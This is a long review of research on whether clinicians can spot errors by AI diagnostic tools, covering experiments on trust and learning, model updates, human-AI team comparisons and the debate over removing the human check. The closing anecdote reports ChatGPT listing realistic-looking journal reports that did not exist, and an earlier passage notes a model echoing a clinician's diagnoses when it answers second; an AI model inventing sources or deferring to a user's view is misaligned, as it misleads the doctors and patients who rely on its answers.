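The physicians couldn't use their medical knowledge to judge the AI, because Lyndsay syndrome is an invented disease. The doctor with the headache patient, by contrast, knows a good deal about arteritis and might see that the LLM's advice makes no sense. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the AI may have been a sensible response to this ignorance, since doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The physicians weren't told whether the AI had been validated and probably assumed that it had. They might have paid more attention to the outcomes if they had thought the AI was experimental.

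In other ways, the task was much easier than practice. The physicians saw 60 patients with the same disease in a row, had only two options and learned each outcome immediately. The results therefore apply best to tools whose output clinicians cannot check independently, such as a score that predicts who will respond to a new drug. They are weaker evidence about LLM advice on familiar diseases.

As in the experiments, a clinician's decisions determine which outcomes she sees, whatever the disease. If a tool wrongly predicts that a treatment will not help a patient and she withholds it, she never finds out that it would have worked. If a tool wrongly reports a bacterial infection and she prescribes an antibiotic, the symptoms may go away on their own and make the tool look right.

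### Error patterns that people can and cannot learn

The assembly-line experiments by Bansal and colleagues show which kinds of error patterns people can learn when feedback is immediate and complete. In one of the easier versions of the task, an online crowd worker eventually learned that the AI, Marvin, failed on small circles.

In other versions, the researchers made the rule more complicated. Workers earned less when Marvin failed on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on only one. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider. Each version had 25 workers. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, so the results probably overstate how well the average worker did.

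The researchers then added randomness to Marvin's errors. In two versions, Marvin erred on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule but was always right about the rest. Workers took longer to trust it where it was reliable, but they still improved, and the share making the best choice rose towards 100%. In another version, Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not. Workers hardly improved in this version, and the share making the best choice stayed near 50%.

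The pay may explain part of this failure. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. Accepting Marvin's advice on the ordinary objects therefore earned them an average of only 1 cent when it was wrong on 15% of them (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it was always right about them. Ignoring Marvin cost nothing, so workers had little to gain from working out the rule. A doctor might also sensibly stop using a tool that makes that many unexplained errors.

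LLMs probably make both regular and erratic errors. Amoei and colleagues describe errors that depend on the order of the facts in the prompt, which would look random to a doctor. If clinicians learn as the crowd workers did, even a modest number of such errors could keep them from noticing a regular pattern in the others.

But some of the errors are consistent. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult cases from real patients, and all seven failed on the same 11. They usually failed in the same way, although a system sometimes gave a different answer when given the same case on another date. Surgeons could easily learn to check for some of these failures, such as that no system graded the two sides separately when a patient had a deformity on both sides of the body. Knowing about other failures wouldn't help. All seven systems missed a hidden second fracture on a hip X-ray,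 and a surgeon can't recognise that type of case without finding the fracture herself.

### How an update can undo the learning

Bansal and colleagues summarise companion work, also done outside the clinic, in which updating an AI to a more accurate version could make people and the AI perform worse together, because what users had learned about the old version no longer held. The researchers measure how well an update avoids this problem by its compatibility, which is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

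An update with high compatibility can still do harm. Suppose that an LLM is wrong on 80 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor has learned to overrule it on 60 of them. An update cuts the errors to 60, but 40 of these are on cases that the old version got right. She still catches 15 of the 20 old errors that remain, but none of the new ones, because she has learned to trust the LLM on those cases. The number of errors she misses rises from 20 to 45, even though the new version is more accurate and its compatibility is about 96%.

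Developers can reduce the problem by training the new version with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old one handled correctly. Bansal and colleagues also suggest that it may be worth giving up a little accuracy to get errors that users can predict. A hospital could at least ask the vendor which kinds of case the updated version handles worse.

### The same accuracy under two labels

If clinicians learn so slowly from experience, it might be better to tell them how often a tool errs. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) tested how doctors use such figures. In late 2025, 372 Danish primary care physicians, from about a fifth of the country's clinics, read six written cases of possible urinary tract infection. For each case, they estimated the probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics, then did both again after seeing a positive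 or negative result.

The researchers told some physicians that the result came from a urine dipstick, a quick test they use routinely, and others that it came from a hypothetical AI tool that predicts laboratory results from the patient's records. Both were described as detecting 80% of infections (sensitivity) and correctly clearing 60% of patients without one (specificity). A positive result therefore doubles the odds of infection (0.80 ÷ 0.40), while a negative result divides them by three (0.20 ÷ 0.60), so a negative result should change a doctor's estimate more.

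Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, and by about 7.6 points less than that after an AI result. About a third of the physicians with the AI tool barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick. The next table applies the study's fitted averages to a patient who seems to have a 50% chance of infection before the result.

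| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct estimate from the stated accuracy | 67% | 25% |
| Physicians with a dipstick result | 68% | 23% |
| Physicians with an AI result | 65% | 35% |

The physicians were close to correct with the dipstick. With the AI, they gave too little weight to negative results in particular, even if they used the tool. After a negative result, physicians with the AI were 15 percentage points less likely to drop an antibiotic they had planned to prescribe than with the dipstick. Their overall prescribing rate after negative results was also 31% higher, though that difference could be due to chance.

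Huang and colleagues attribute the good performance with the dipstick to training, which teaches doctors that this kind of test is better at ruling out infection than at confirming it. Before the researchers gave them any figures, the physicians estimated the dipstick's sensitivity at 76% and its specificity at 50% on average, close to the published 81% and 58%. This is some of the more encouraging evidence that clinicians can know a tool's error rates fairly well, at least on average, when the tool is a simple test that medical schools teach and whose accuracy stays the same. Giving physicians two printed percentages for a new tool did not have the same effect.

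Some of the caution about the AI may have been justified. The tool used the patient's medical history, some of which the physicians had already considered in their first estimates. If the AI's result partly repeats what a doctor already knows, it should change her estimate less than a new urine measurement would. But this would not easily explain why physicians neglected negative results more than positive ones. The physicians' own comments were often blunter, and one wrote, "I don't trust AI yet."

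The physicians were less careful about repeated information in three further cases, where an AI result and a dipstick result always agreed. The researchers told some of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick result added little or nothing. These physicians should have changed their estimates by about 7 points less than those who thought the results were independent, but they changed them by about the same amount. In a comparison of matching cases, physicians prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often when a redundant positive dipstick accompanied a positive AI result.

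The Danish physicians relied too little on a sound AI, while the people treating Lyndsay syndrome relied too much on a useless one. One likely reason is that the Danish physicians had symptoms and years of experience to go on, and the others had only the label. The Danish experiment did not show the physicians any outcomes, so it does not show whether they would have come to trust the AI as they trust the dipstick.

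### Learning the work instead of the tool

Clinicians learn from working with AI, but they may learn little about its errors. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, taught 576 medical novices at a Chinese teaching hospital to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Those who had AI help during training were more accurate later, even without it. But AI help during training also led novices to make more of the same errors as each other than AI help during diagnosis did. This result alone doesn't establish that they learned any of those errors from the AI. If they did, they would struggle to notice when it made them again.

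In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of a tool in live use, clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes of their own before the tool flagged them. Huang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which radiologists who received feedback while reading lung scans became more productive and rejected the AI's information less often. The lower rejection rate could mean either that they had learned when the AI was right or that they had stopped checking it.

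### How long it takes to learn on the job

Most clinicians would probably struggle to learn an error pattern from their own patients, however good they were at drawing conclusions, because they would discover too few of the errors. Suppose a doctor uses an LLM for 100 cases a week, and two of them are of a type on which it is weak, such as new headaches in older patients. If it is wrong on 20% of that type, it makes 0.4 such errors a week. If she learns the outcome in a quarter of her cases, she discovers one of these errors every ten weeks on average.

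The clinician has about a 36% chance of finding out about no such errors in ten weeks. Even if she finds out about one, it probably won't stand out. If the LLM is wrong on 2% of her other cases, she will also find out about roughly five of those errors in the same ten weeks, which leaves her with six errors to explain, only one of which involves a headache.

A doctor who has seen an AI make no errors in *n* cases can rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above roughly 3/*n*. This is known as the rule of three. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The rule slightly overstates the limit for short runs. For ten correct suggestions in a row, like those at the start of the mammography experiment, it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

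The doctor in the example learns the outcomes of 25 cases a week, but only one case every two weeks is of the weak type. The rule of three shows how long she would need to rule out various error rates, even if she never saw an error.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed without an error | Time needed for all cases together | Time needed for the weak type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | 15 | Less than a week | 30 weeks |
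| Above 10% | 30 | Just over a week | 60 weeks |
| Above 2% | 150 | 6 weeks | 300 weeks |

She could therefore get a fair idea of the LLM's overall error rate within a couple of months, but would need nearly six years to establish that it was safe on headaches. By then the vendor would probably have replaced it several times. These figures are optimistic, because the rule holds only if the cases whose outcomes she learns are typical of the rest, and she may be least likely to hear about patients who came to harm.

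Fifty doctors with the same caseload would do much better if they pooled their records. In four weeks, they would learn the outcomes of about 100 cases of the weak type and find about 20 errors. They would also find about 98 errors in 4,900 other cases. The difference between error rates of 20% and 2% would be obvious if someone had recorded the LLM's advice and sorted the cases by type.

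## Comparisons of clinicians, models and the two together

Clinicians often miss an AI model's errors and are slow to learn where it fails. If the model is also more accurate than they are, having them check its answers may not improve them. Researchers can test this by scoring clinicians alone, the model alone, and clinicians who use the model. Most of these comparisons measure error rates, which show whether clinicians using the model are wrong less often than either alone, but not whether they recognised any particular model error.

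### A trial with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that made this question prominent. In late 2023, the researchers gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All the physicians could use their usual resources, such as medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians wrote three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The researchers also had GPT-4 answer each case three times on its own.

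| | Median score | Adjusted difference from physicians without GPT-4 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without GPT-4 | 74% | |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 2 points (−4 to 8) |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 16 points (2 to 30) |

GPT-4 is long out of date, but in the 2026 trial that accompanied NOHARM, many AI systems working alone still scored higher than doctors who had AI help.

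The physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than the control group, about an eighth of the roughly 16-point gain they would have made by simply copying its answers. One explanation is that they read good advice and rejected it, as physicians in the skin study often seem to have done.

But the gap between GPT-4 alone and physicians using it probably overstates how much good advice the physicians turned down, because many of them may never have seen it. Goh and colleagues had refined their prompt over several attempts, while the physicians wrote their own without any training. The researchers suggest that this may explain why GPT-4 did so much better alone.

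The scoring also rewarded completeness. GPT-4 could fill in every box in seconds, while a typical physician spent about nine minutes on a case and finished five of the six cases. A physician who agreed with GPT-4 but didn't copy out all its reasons would have lost marks. GPT-4's score is based on only 18 answers, so the confidence interval is wide, from 2 to 30 points.

### Results across many studies

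The result of a single trial with six cases could be due to chance, but pooled results are similar. Amoei and colleagues report that a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues of collaboration between people and LLMs in clinical medicine found that teams did not reliably do better than the better partner alone.

A broader review of 52 clinical studies of medical AI found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that teams of clinicians and AI rarely combine the strengths of both, according to the abstract reproduced in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion piece that apparently describes the same review, reports that clinicians with AI did 7 percentage points better than clinicians alone. Fewer than half of the teams did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

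A hospital whose doctors now work without AI can therefore expect some benefit from adding it. There is much less reason to expect that adding a doctor to an AI that could work alone will make the answers more accurate.

Comparing a team with the better of its two members, however, is slightly biased against the team. In a small study, chance partly determines whether the clinician or the model scores higher, so the higher score tends to overstate how good that member is. A team that is truly as good as its better member will therefore often appear worse.

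The 52-study review also found that teams gained more when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made an initial judgement first. Clinicians who see the AI's answer from the start probably adopt more of both its right and wrong answers, which improves their average performance if the AI is usually right. So although the result seems to contradict the advice to commit to a diagnosis before looking at the AI's output, it doesn't show that clinicians became better at spotting errors.

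To show how AI advice changes clinicians' diagnoses, researchers have to record what clinicians thought before and after they saw it. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports a correction rate, the share of initially wrong diagnoses that clinicians corrected with the AI's help, and a misleading rate, the share of initially correct diagnoses that they wrongly abandoned. Both kinds of change occurred, and the AI helped most with rare diseases, where physicians alone were weakest.

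### Why pooled answers did better

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) report more hopeful results in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. A physician and an LLM together were more accurate than either alone, and groups that mixed several physicians with LLMs did better than groups of only one kind. They used 2,133 vignettes and 40,762 answers from physicians on the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on cases, and asked five LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case.

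No physician in this study saw an LLM's answer. The researchers combined the lists afterwards with a formula in which each source gives a diagnosis a score of

weight ÷ rank

where the weight reflects how accurate that source was on a separate set of cases. Suppose that an LLM has a weight of 1.2 and lists tension headache first and arteritis second. A doctor with a weight of 1 lists arteritis first and migraine second. Tension headache scores 1.2, arteritis scores 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, and migraine scores 0.5. Arteritis comes out on top, although the more accurate source had ranked it second.

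The method worked because physicians and LLMs often failed on different cases. The best LLM left the right diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, and individual physicians named it in about 30% of those. Physicians left it off in 49% of all cases, and the best LLM named it in about half of those.

These figures imply that the physician and the best LLM both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases. If their errors were independent, they would both have missed it in about 17%. The ratio is 1.4, which is above the illustrative limit of 1.2 in the audit that Amoei and colleagues propose. Pooling still improved accuracy, so a second opinion can help even when errors are not independent.

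Mixed groups also benefited because physicians and LLMs tended to make different mistakes when both were wrong. Two LLMs were more likely to give the same wrong diagnosis than an LLM and a physician were. In a mixed group, votes for the right diagnosis therefore added up while wrong votes were spread across different diagnoses.

Zöller and colleagues' result is compatible with the GPT-4 trial's because the formula and the physicians combined the answers differently. The formula weights the LLM's answer by its past accuracy, however confident the physician is. A physician who reads an LLM's answer decides for herself how much weight to give it, and she may dismiss a correct answer for the same reason that her own diagnosis was wrong. A mixed group's answers can therefore include the right diagnosis even when the physician making the decision doesn't choose it.

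In practice, the clinician's answer can also easily influence the model's. Amoei and colleagues describe a trial by Everett and colleagues in which the model answered either before or after the clinician. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A formula that combines the clinician's answer with a model answer given second would partly count the clinician's opinion twice.

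The results of Zöller and colleagues probably overstate what a clinic would gain from combining physicians with LLMs. The platform's editors may choose cases for their teaching value, which would leave out many of the simple cases that doctors see every day. The study also treats all wrong diagnoses as equally bad. Adding physicians helped the weakest LLM most and the best LLM least, and the models tested are now old, so one doctor's vote may add less to a current model, or nothing.

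### The argument for removing the human check

In August 2026, *JAMA* published an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out their case. They argue that LLMs already surpass physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. Where AI alone is consistently better, they think a doctor who tries to correct its errors is likely to make its performance worse. They expect AI to be ready to work autonomously in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

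Two of the four have a financial interest in that future. Neal Khosla is the chief executive of Curai Health, which treats patients online with AI and, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases. Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The AMA, which has led the opposition to the essay, represents doctors and so has an opposing interest.

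The essay is closer to expert opinion than the angry response to it might suggest. Robert Wachter, head of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, and one of the essay's main critics, accepts that AI will often beat doctors when someone gives it a well-chosen set of facts. The physician and commentator Vinay Prasad calls the essay's central claim "absolutely possible". The argument depends on whether the models are better than doctors with real patients, and whether doctors introduce more errors into the models' answers than they correct.

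### Whether the models are better with real patients

Some of the comparisons the essay cites are uneven. OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians worked without the colleagues, textbooks and internet they would normally use for a puzzling patient.

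The gap is smaller in some other studies. Hindustan Times cites a 2026 test on 311 simulated health records in which an autonomous system called MIRA diagnosed 87.8% correctly and physicians 78.1%. Emanuel and his colleagues acknowledge a few recent studies in which physicians alone matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features.

In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. This is a narrow task with a clear target, though, and some of the advantage may come from adjusting the dose more often rather than from better judgement.

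Diagnosis is harder to hand over to AI because someone has to find the relevant facts first. Wachter cites an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues in which AI did much worse when lay people described a case to it than when it received the written vignette. In a reply published in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the lay people were describing somebody else's symptoms. One had read that the patient had the worst headache of their life but told the AI only that it was "bad". They argue that a real patient would have said how bad it was.

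Expert physicians rated how well human doctors and AMIE, a Google system for interviewing patients, took a history in 159 simulated consultations. They rated AMIE favourably 97% of the time on drawing out the patient's complaints, compared with 50% for the doctors, and 68% on medication history, compared with 45%. But the patients were actors who, like the participants in the Oxford study, were presenting somebody else's symptoms. The actors were better prepared, but neither study shows what a frightened or forgetful patient would leave out.

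A study by Zeltzer and colleagues is more persuasive because it used 461 real visits. The AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended a treatment. A physician then saw the patient and the AI's recommendation before making her own recommendation. According to Emanuel and Baker-Butler, the physicians' recommendations were worse on average than the AI's. This is good evidence that AI can gather enough facts for some kinds of visit, but the study compared recommendations, not patients' outcomes, so it doesn't show that the patients would have fared better without the physicians.

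### Whether a doctor makes a better model worse

The essay's main support for this premise is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than people alone. When the AI was better, the two together did significantly worse than the AI alone.

This result is plausible because people who are good at a task can also judge advice about it. But it is an average over many tasks and ways of working, most of them outside medicine, so it does not mean that every human check on a better-performing model does harm.

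The checker has little room for error. Suppose she corrects half of the model's wrong answers and all errors are equally severe. She improves on the model only if she introduces fewer errors than she corrects.

| Model's accuracy | Wrong answers she corrects per 1,000 | Share of right answers she can spoil before she does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 50 | 5.6% |
| 97% | 15 | 1.5% |
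| 99% | 5 | 0.5% |

In the mammography experiment with planted errors, very experienced radiologists gave the correct grade on 45.5% of the mammograms where the system's suggestion was wrong, but they also departed from about 18% of its right suggestions. At those rates, their grades would be more accurate than the system's if it was right less than about 72% of the time, and less accurate if it was right more often. For the inexperienced radiologists, that threshold is about 49%. Good radiologists often disagree about grades, so these thresholds are specific to that experiment, but they support Emanuel and his colleagues better than many of the studies the group cites.

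The essay gives two reasons why doctors would check badly. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies of algorithm aversion have found it, and it is strongest in highly trained experts. The Danish physicians who gave too little weight to an AI's negative results fit this description. But physicians in the X-ray experiment followed an AI's advice about as readily as a radiologist's, and they often followed wrong advice. Doctors seem able to reject good advice and accept bad advice from the same tool, which makes their checking less useful than aversion alone would.

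The other reason is deskilling, the loss of ability through lack of practice. Endoscopists who used AI to help find growths in the bowel appear to have become worse at finding them without it. If this is common, today's experiments overestimate how well doctors will check AI in ten years. But a hospital whose doctors have lost their skills has nobody to take over when the AI fails, so deskilling is as good a reason to make doctors practise without AI as to remove them from the process.

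Emanuel and Baker-Butler also point to the harm doctors already do, citing an estimate of 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. They compare supervised AI to human drivers with automatic safety features, who they say kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. These figures may support replacing doctors at some tasks, but they are weak evidence about doctors checking AI. The drivers weren't supervising a better driver, and most of the wrong diagnoses involved doctors who had no AI to check.

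### Severe errors and better outcomes

A clinician who checks a model's answers can introduce more errors than she corrects and still reduce harm, if the errors she corrects are more serious. If they are ten times as harmful as the ones she introduces, she can change about 15% of a 97% accurate model's right answers to wrong ones before she does net harm, compared with 1.5% if all errors are equally harmful. A study that counts all wrong diagnoses equally could then show the drop in accuracy but miss the reduction in harm.

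The opposite is also possible. Omissions make up most severe errors in the best models, and a doctor is likely to find them harder to notice than a wrong dose. If she adjusts details but overlooks missing treatments, she may lower the model's accuracy and leave its worst errors uncorrected. Comparisons of average scores cannot distinguish these possibilities. Emanuel and his colleagues' own caveats include unpredictable behaviour in adversarial tests, which are designed to make a model fail.

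Better decisions may also fail to improve patients' health. Ranji argues in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* that medicine's decades of work on quality improvement give reason for caution. In a 2026 Kenyan trial, for example, AI improved diagnoses without significantly reducing treatment failure, Hindustan Times reports.

### Who examines the patient and answers for the outcome

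"AI can reason like a physician; what comes next?", a 2026 commentary in *Science* by Flinders University researchers, objects that text-based cases leave out much of a doctor's work. According to TUN's *Medical AI Outpaces Safety Checks, Researchers Warn*, the missing parts include physical examination, listening to patients and understanding their circumstances. Goh and colleagues likewise warned that GPT-4's high score in their own trial did not mean that it should diagnose patients without supervision, because clinicians had chosen and summarised the facts in every vignette.

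This objection is strongest where the doctor has information that the AI lacks. Someone has to touch the scalp of the man with the headache to find out that it is tender. A chatbot could ask him whether it hurts to comb his hair, but he might not have noticed. If the doctor overrules the LLM because she found the scalp tender, she is adding a fact rather than disagreeing about the same text. Most of the experiments gave clinicians and models the same information, so they could not measure this contribution.

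Wachter compares doctors to hotel and apartment doormen, whose job seemed obsolete once doors opened automatically. Doormen also do other work, such as taking in parcels, and many luxury buildings still employ them. Wachter expects patients to keep valuing what doctors do beyond diagnosis and treatment choice. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping doormen around "doesn't cause deaths", whereas keeping doctors who interfere with a better AI might. But a doctor could examine patients, explain a prognosis and help them choose without having the power to change every diagnosis.

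Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who both worked on the 2024 GPT-4 trial, argue in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions even if AI becomes better at diagnosis. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they believe AI cannot accept risk or take responsibility for an outcome, however accurate it is. Even a correct diagnosis of arteritis, for example, would not settle whether a man with diabetes should start high-dose steroids, which raise blood sugar, before his biopsy.

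A doctor can be accountable for an AI's answers without judging each one again. The head of a hospital laboratory is responsible for its blood tests but doesn't repeat them, because the laboratory tests its machines regularly and investigates failures. The Flinders researchers ask for supervision and evaluation comparable to what doctors receive, and experienced doctors don't have a colleague approve every decision. At present, though, the law is a serious obstacle, because a doctor who must answer for an AI's mistakes can hardly agree not to correct them. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* notes that liability rules generally assume that physicians exercise independent judgement when they use AI.

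### When checking helps and when it harms

A clinician's check of a model's answer is most likely to help when she is at least as good as the model at the task or has relevant information that the model lacks. It also helps if she overrules the model only for a specific reason, such as an examination finding or a missing treatment. She will then change fewer right answers to wrong ones, although she may still miss errors that she has no particular reason to suspect.

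A clinician's checking of a model's answers is most likely to do harm when the model is much more accurate than she is, she sees only what the model saw, and she can change any answer on a hunch. Many LLM consultations in primary care may come close to meeting these conditions. The harm is greater if she is tired or has stopped practising the task herself.

A hospital could keep human judgement without always letting either the clinician or the models decide. Zöller and colleagues suggest asking another expert only when the first clinician disagrees with a group of LLMs or has little confidence in her own diagnosis. This preserves the benefit of separate opinions, but the clinician must record hers before she sees the models' answers, and the method doesn't catch cases where she confidently makes the same error as the models.

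For some narrow tasks, clinicians can control an AI before it gives any advice. In 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a system that gives adults with type 2 diabetes instructions on how much insulin to take. Clinicians set the targets and limits in advance, and the system can withhold advice or direct a patient to seek help. Clinicians no longer have to catch each error, but the system's safety depends on whether those limits cover the cases in which it fails.

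## What clinicians and health executives say in surveys and interviews

Clinicians who set limits for an AI tool in advance and executives who decide which departments may use it have to predict where it will fail. Interviews and surveys record how often they think a tool errs, on which cases, and whether they think they would spot an individual error, but rarely show whether these beliefs are correct.

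### The errors doctors expect

Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten physicians, many of them still in training. (XAI is explainable AI, software that gives reasons for its output.) Each physician looked at a mock-up of a hospital record system that included an AI recommendation and imagined using the system to choose a drug dose. The researchers asked what mistakes the computer might make and what mistakes the physicians and their colleagues might make while using it. They left the law out of their questions to avoid steering the answers.

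The physicians expected most of the system's mistakes to come from its data. The system would lack information that a doctor gathers at the bedside, such as the results of a physical examination or the patient's social problems. Its training data might not include enough patients like theirs, or might come from a different region. The patient's record might contain typing errors. Guidelines might change before the system was updated. One physician feared a "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which the system's poor recommendations would reinforce themselves.

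Some of these beliefs about how an AI errs are useful, because a doctor who expects it to lack examination findings knows when to rely on her own. But the physicians based their expectations largely on the record systems and colleagues they already knew. Six of them wondered how to adapt as the technology changed. None raised the danger, which Mansi and Riedl take from legal scholarship, that an AI that reads retinal images could keep improving overall but get worse at detecting one variant of a disease. They also didn't list the kind of erratic failure that NOHARM found, where a model's advice gets worse after a change that should make no difference. The physicians were picturing a system that recommends doses, so people who use chatbots every day might give a different list.

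One physician said that if the system's reasoning left out a known risk of a drug, it would be a "huge red flag", and they would worry about everything else on the screen, including information the researchers had said did not come from the AI. However, a physician would notice such an omission only if they already knew the risk. Distrust this broad could also lead them to reject a lot of good advice.

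### The mistakes doctors expect of themselves

All ten physicians worried that doctors would rely on the AI without thinking critically. Eight expected some doctors to accept its recommendation automatically. One imagined a patient with chest pain whose doctor follows the computer's suggestion of acid reflux and misses a heart attack. Another, a trainee, said it is tempting not to think when the hospital is busy, and feared that relying on AI would prevent them from developing their own clinical reasoning.

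The physicians saw more risks in the period when doctors are getting used to a system than in the years afterwards. Three of them worried that patients would be harmed while doctors learned by trial and error when to rely on it. This worry was justified, but they may have underestimated how long the learning takes. For an uncommon type of case, like the headaches in the earlier example, a doctor might never get past the risky early period.

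They relied mainly on their own judgement to protect against all these errors. Nine of the ten said they would start with the patient's information, check their thinking against an established medical algorithm, and look at the AI's recommendation last. One called using the AI "pretty low stakes" for a doctor who keeps thinking, because the doctor can ignore bad suggestions.

Most of the physicians also said they would disregard the AI completely if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. Mansi and Riedl point out that this could produce confirmation bias and cancel the benefits of the AI. In the invented audit of 1,000 cases, clinicians who ignored every disagreement would avoid the 60 errors the model could introduce but still make all 95 of their own. On up to 15 of those, the model's output would match their wrong answer and make them more confident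 in it.

Ignoring the AI may not be the safest course legally. One physician worried that a record of a rejected recommendation could count against them in a lawsuit. Mansi and Riedl also cite an older survey in which 78% of US physicians strongly agreed that relying on clinical judgement instead of diagnostic tests was becoming riskier. If courts came to treat an AI's output like a test result, a doctor might feel safer following it. Research suggests that physicians misjudge their legal risk, but their beliefs about it still affect how they practise.

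### What clinicians want to know about a tool

In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) asked what information would help clinicians use these systems safely. They interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI between August and November 2024. Most interviewees wanted a way to compare the patient being treated with the patients whose data the developers had used. They asked where the data came from, how many patients it covered and whom the developers had excluded.

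This information can prevent a serious kind of misuse. Mingels and colleagues cite a tool called INFLUENCE, which estimates the risk that breast cancer will return after a patient has finished curative treatment. Another research group used it to guide the choice of first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. No one could have spotted the problem from the tool's overall accuracy, because it was measured in patients at a different stage of the disease.

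The clinicians also had trouble with the usual measure of a prediction model's performance, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who will develop the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who will not. A nurse can't easily turn that into a number of missed patients or false alarms.

Suppose a vendor reports that 20 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and that its sepsis alarm goes off for 16 of them and misses 4. The alarm also goes off for 98 of the 980 patients without sepsis. A nurse who reads this knows that about six alarms in seven will be false and that a silent alarm does not rule out sepsis. These figures are overall error rates. To learn about the error pattern, she would need separate figures for groups such as older patients or those on steroids.

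Clinicians and experts interviewed in one study wanted specific warnings about when not to use a tool, and thought existing warnings were often vague or easy to overlook. The researchers showed them three formats for describing a model. Model Cards are technical summaries that developers write mainly for each other, Model Facts sheets resemble the fact boxes that explain a drug's benefits and risks, and TRIPOD-AI is a checklist for scientific papers. The interviewees thought none of the three was enough by itself.

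The study covered only what people wanted to know, not whether the information would help them recognise errors. It might not, since physicians in the Danish experiment received an AI tool's sensitivity and specificity and still gave too little weight to its negative results. All eight clinicians worked in academic or specialised hospitals, and only one had experience mainly with chatbots. The question of which patients a tool was trained on has no equally useful answer for an LLM, which learned from a vast amount of text rather than a defined group of patients. A warning such as "often omits urgent treatment in new headaches" would be more useful to a primary care doctor, but someone would have to discover the pattern first.

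### Stated caution and actual behaviour

Doctors' behavior in experiments only partly matches what they say they would do. Most of the physicians interviewed said they would reject an AI that disagreed with them. But the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment followed AI advice despite their low opinion of it, and the residents in the Turkish simulation sometimes acted on estimates they doubted.

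The Danish physicians who barely changed their estimates after seeing an AI result behaved more like the physicians in the interviews. They had made their own estimates first, as nine of the ten interviewed physicians planned to do, and doctors who work out an answer before looking at the AI may well stick to it.

Many doctors consult an LLM before they have a firm opinion, so they have nothing to compare with its answer. The doctor with the headache patient is considering arteritis but is not convinced. When the LLM describes arteritis as unlikely, she may not experience this as a disagreement, so a rule to ignore the AI whenever it disagrees with her would not protect her.

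A doctor may also believe that other people need watching more than they do. One of the interviewed physicians asked whether the head of a practice could trust every employee to keep thinking. Another was concerned about nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have less training. This concern is reasonable, because skill at the task helps people resist wrong advice, but wrong recommendations also misled the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

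Discovering a single error can change a doctor's behaviour more than general caution does. Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do* describes how Paul Friedman, a cardiologist at the Mayo Clinic, asked ChatGPT about implanting a defibrillator a few days after heart surgery. He already thought the procedure was feasible and safe. ChatGPT agreed and listed several realistic-looking journal reports. A colleague searched for the reports and found that they did not exist.

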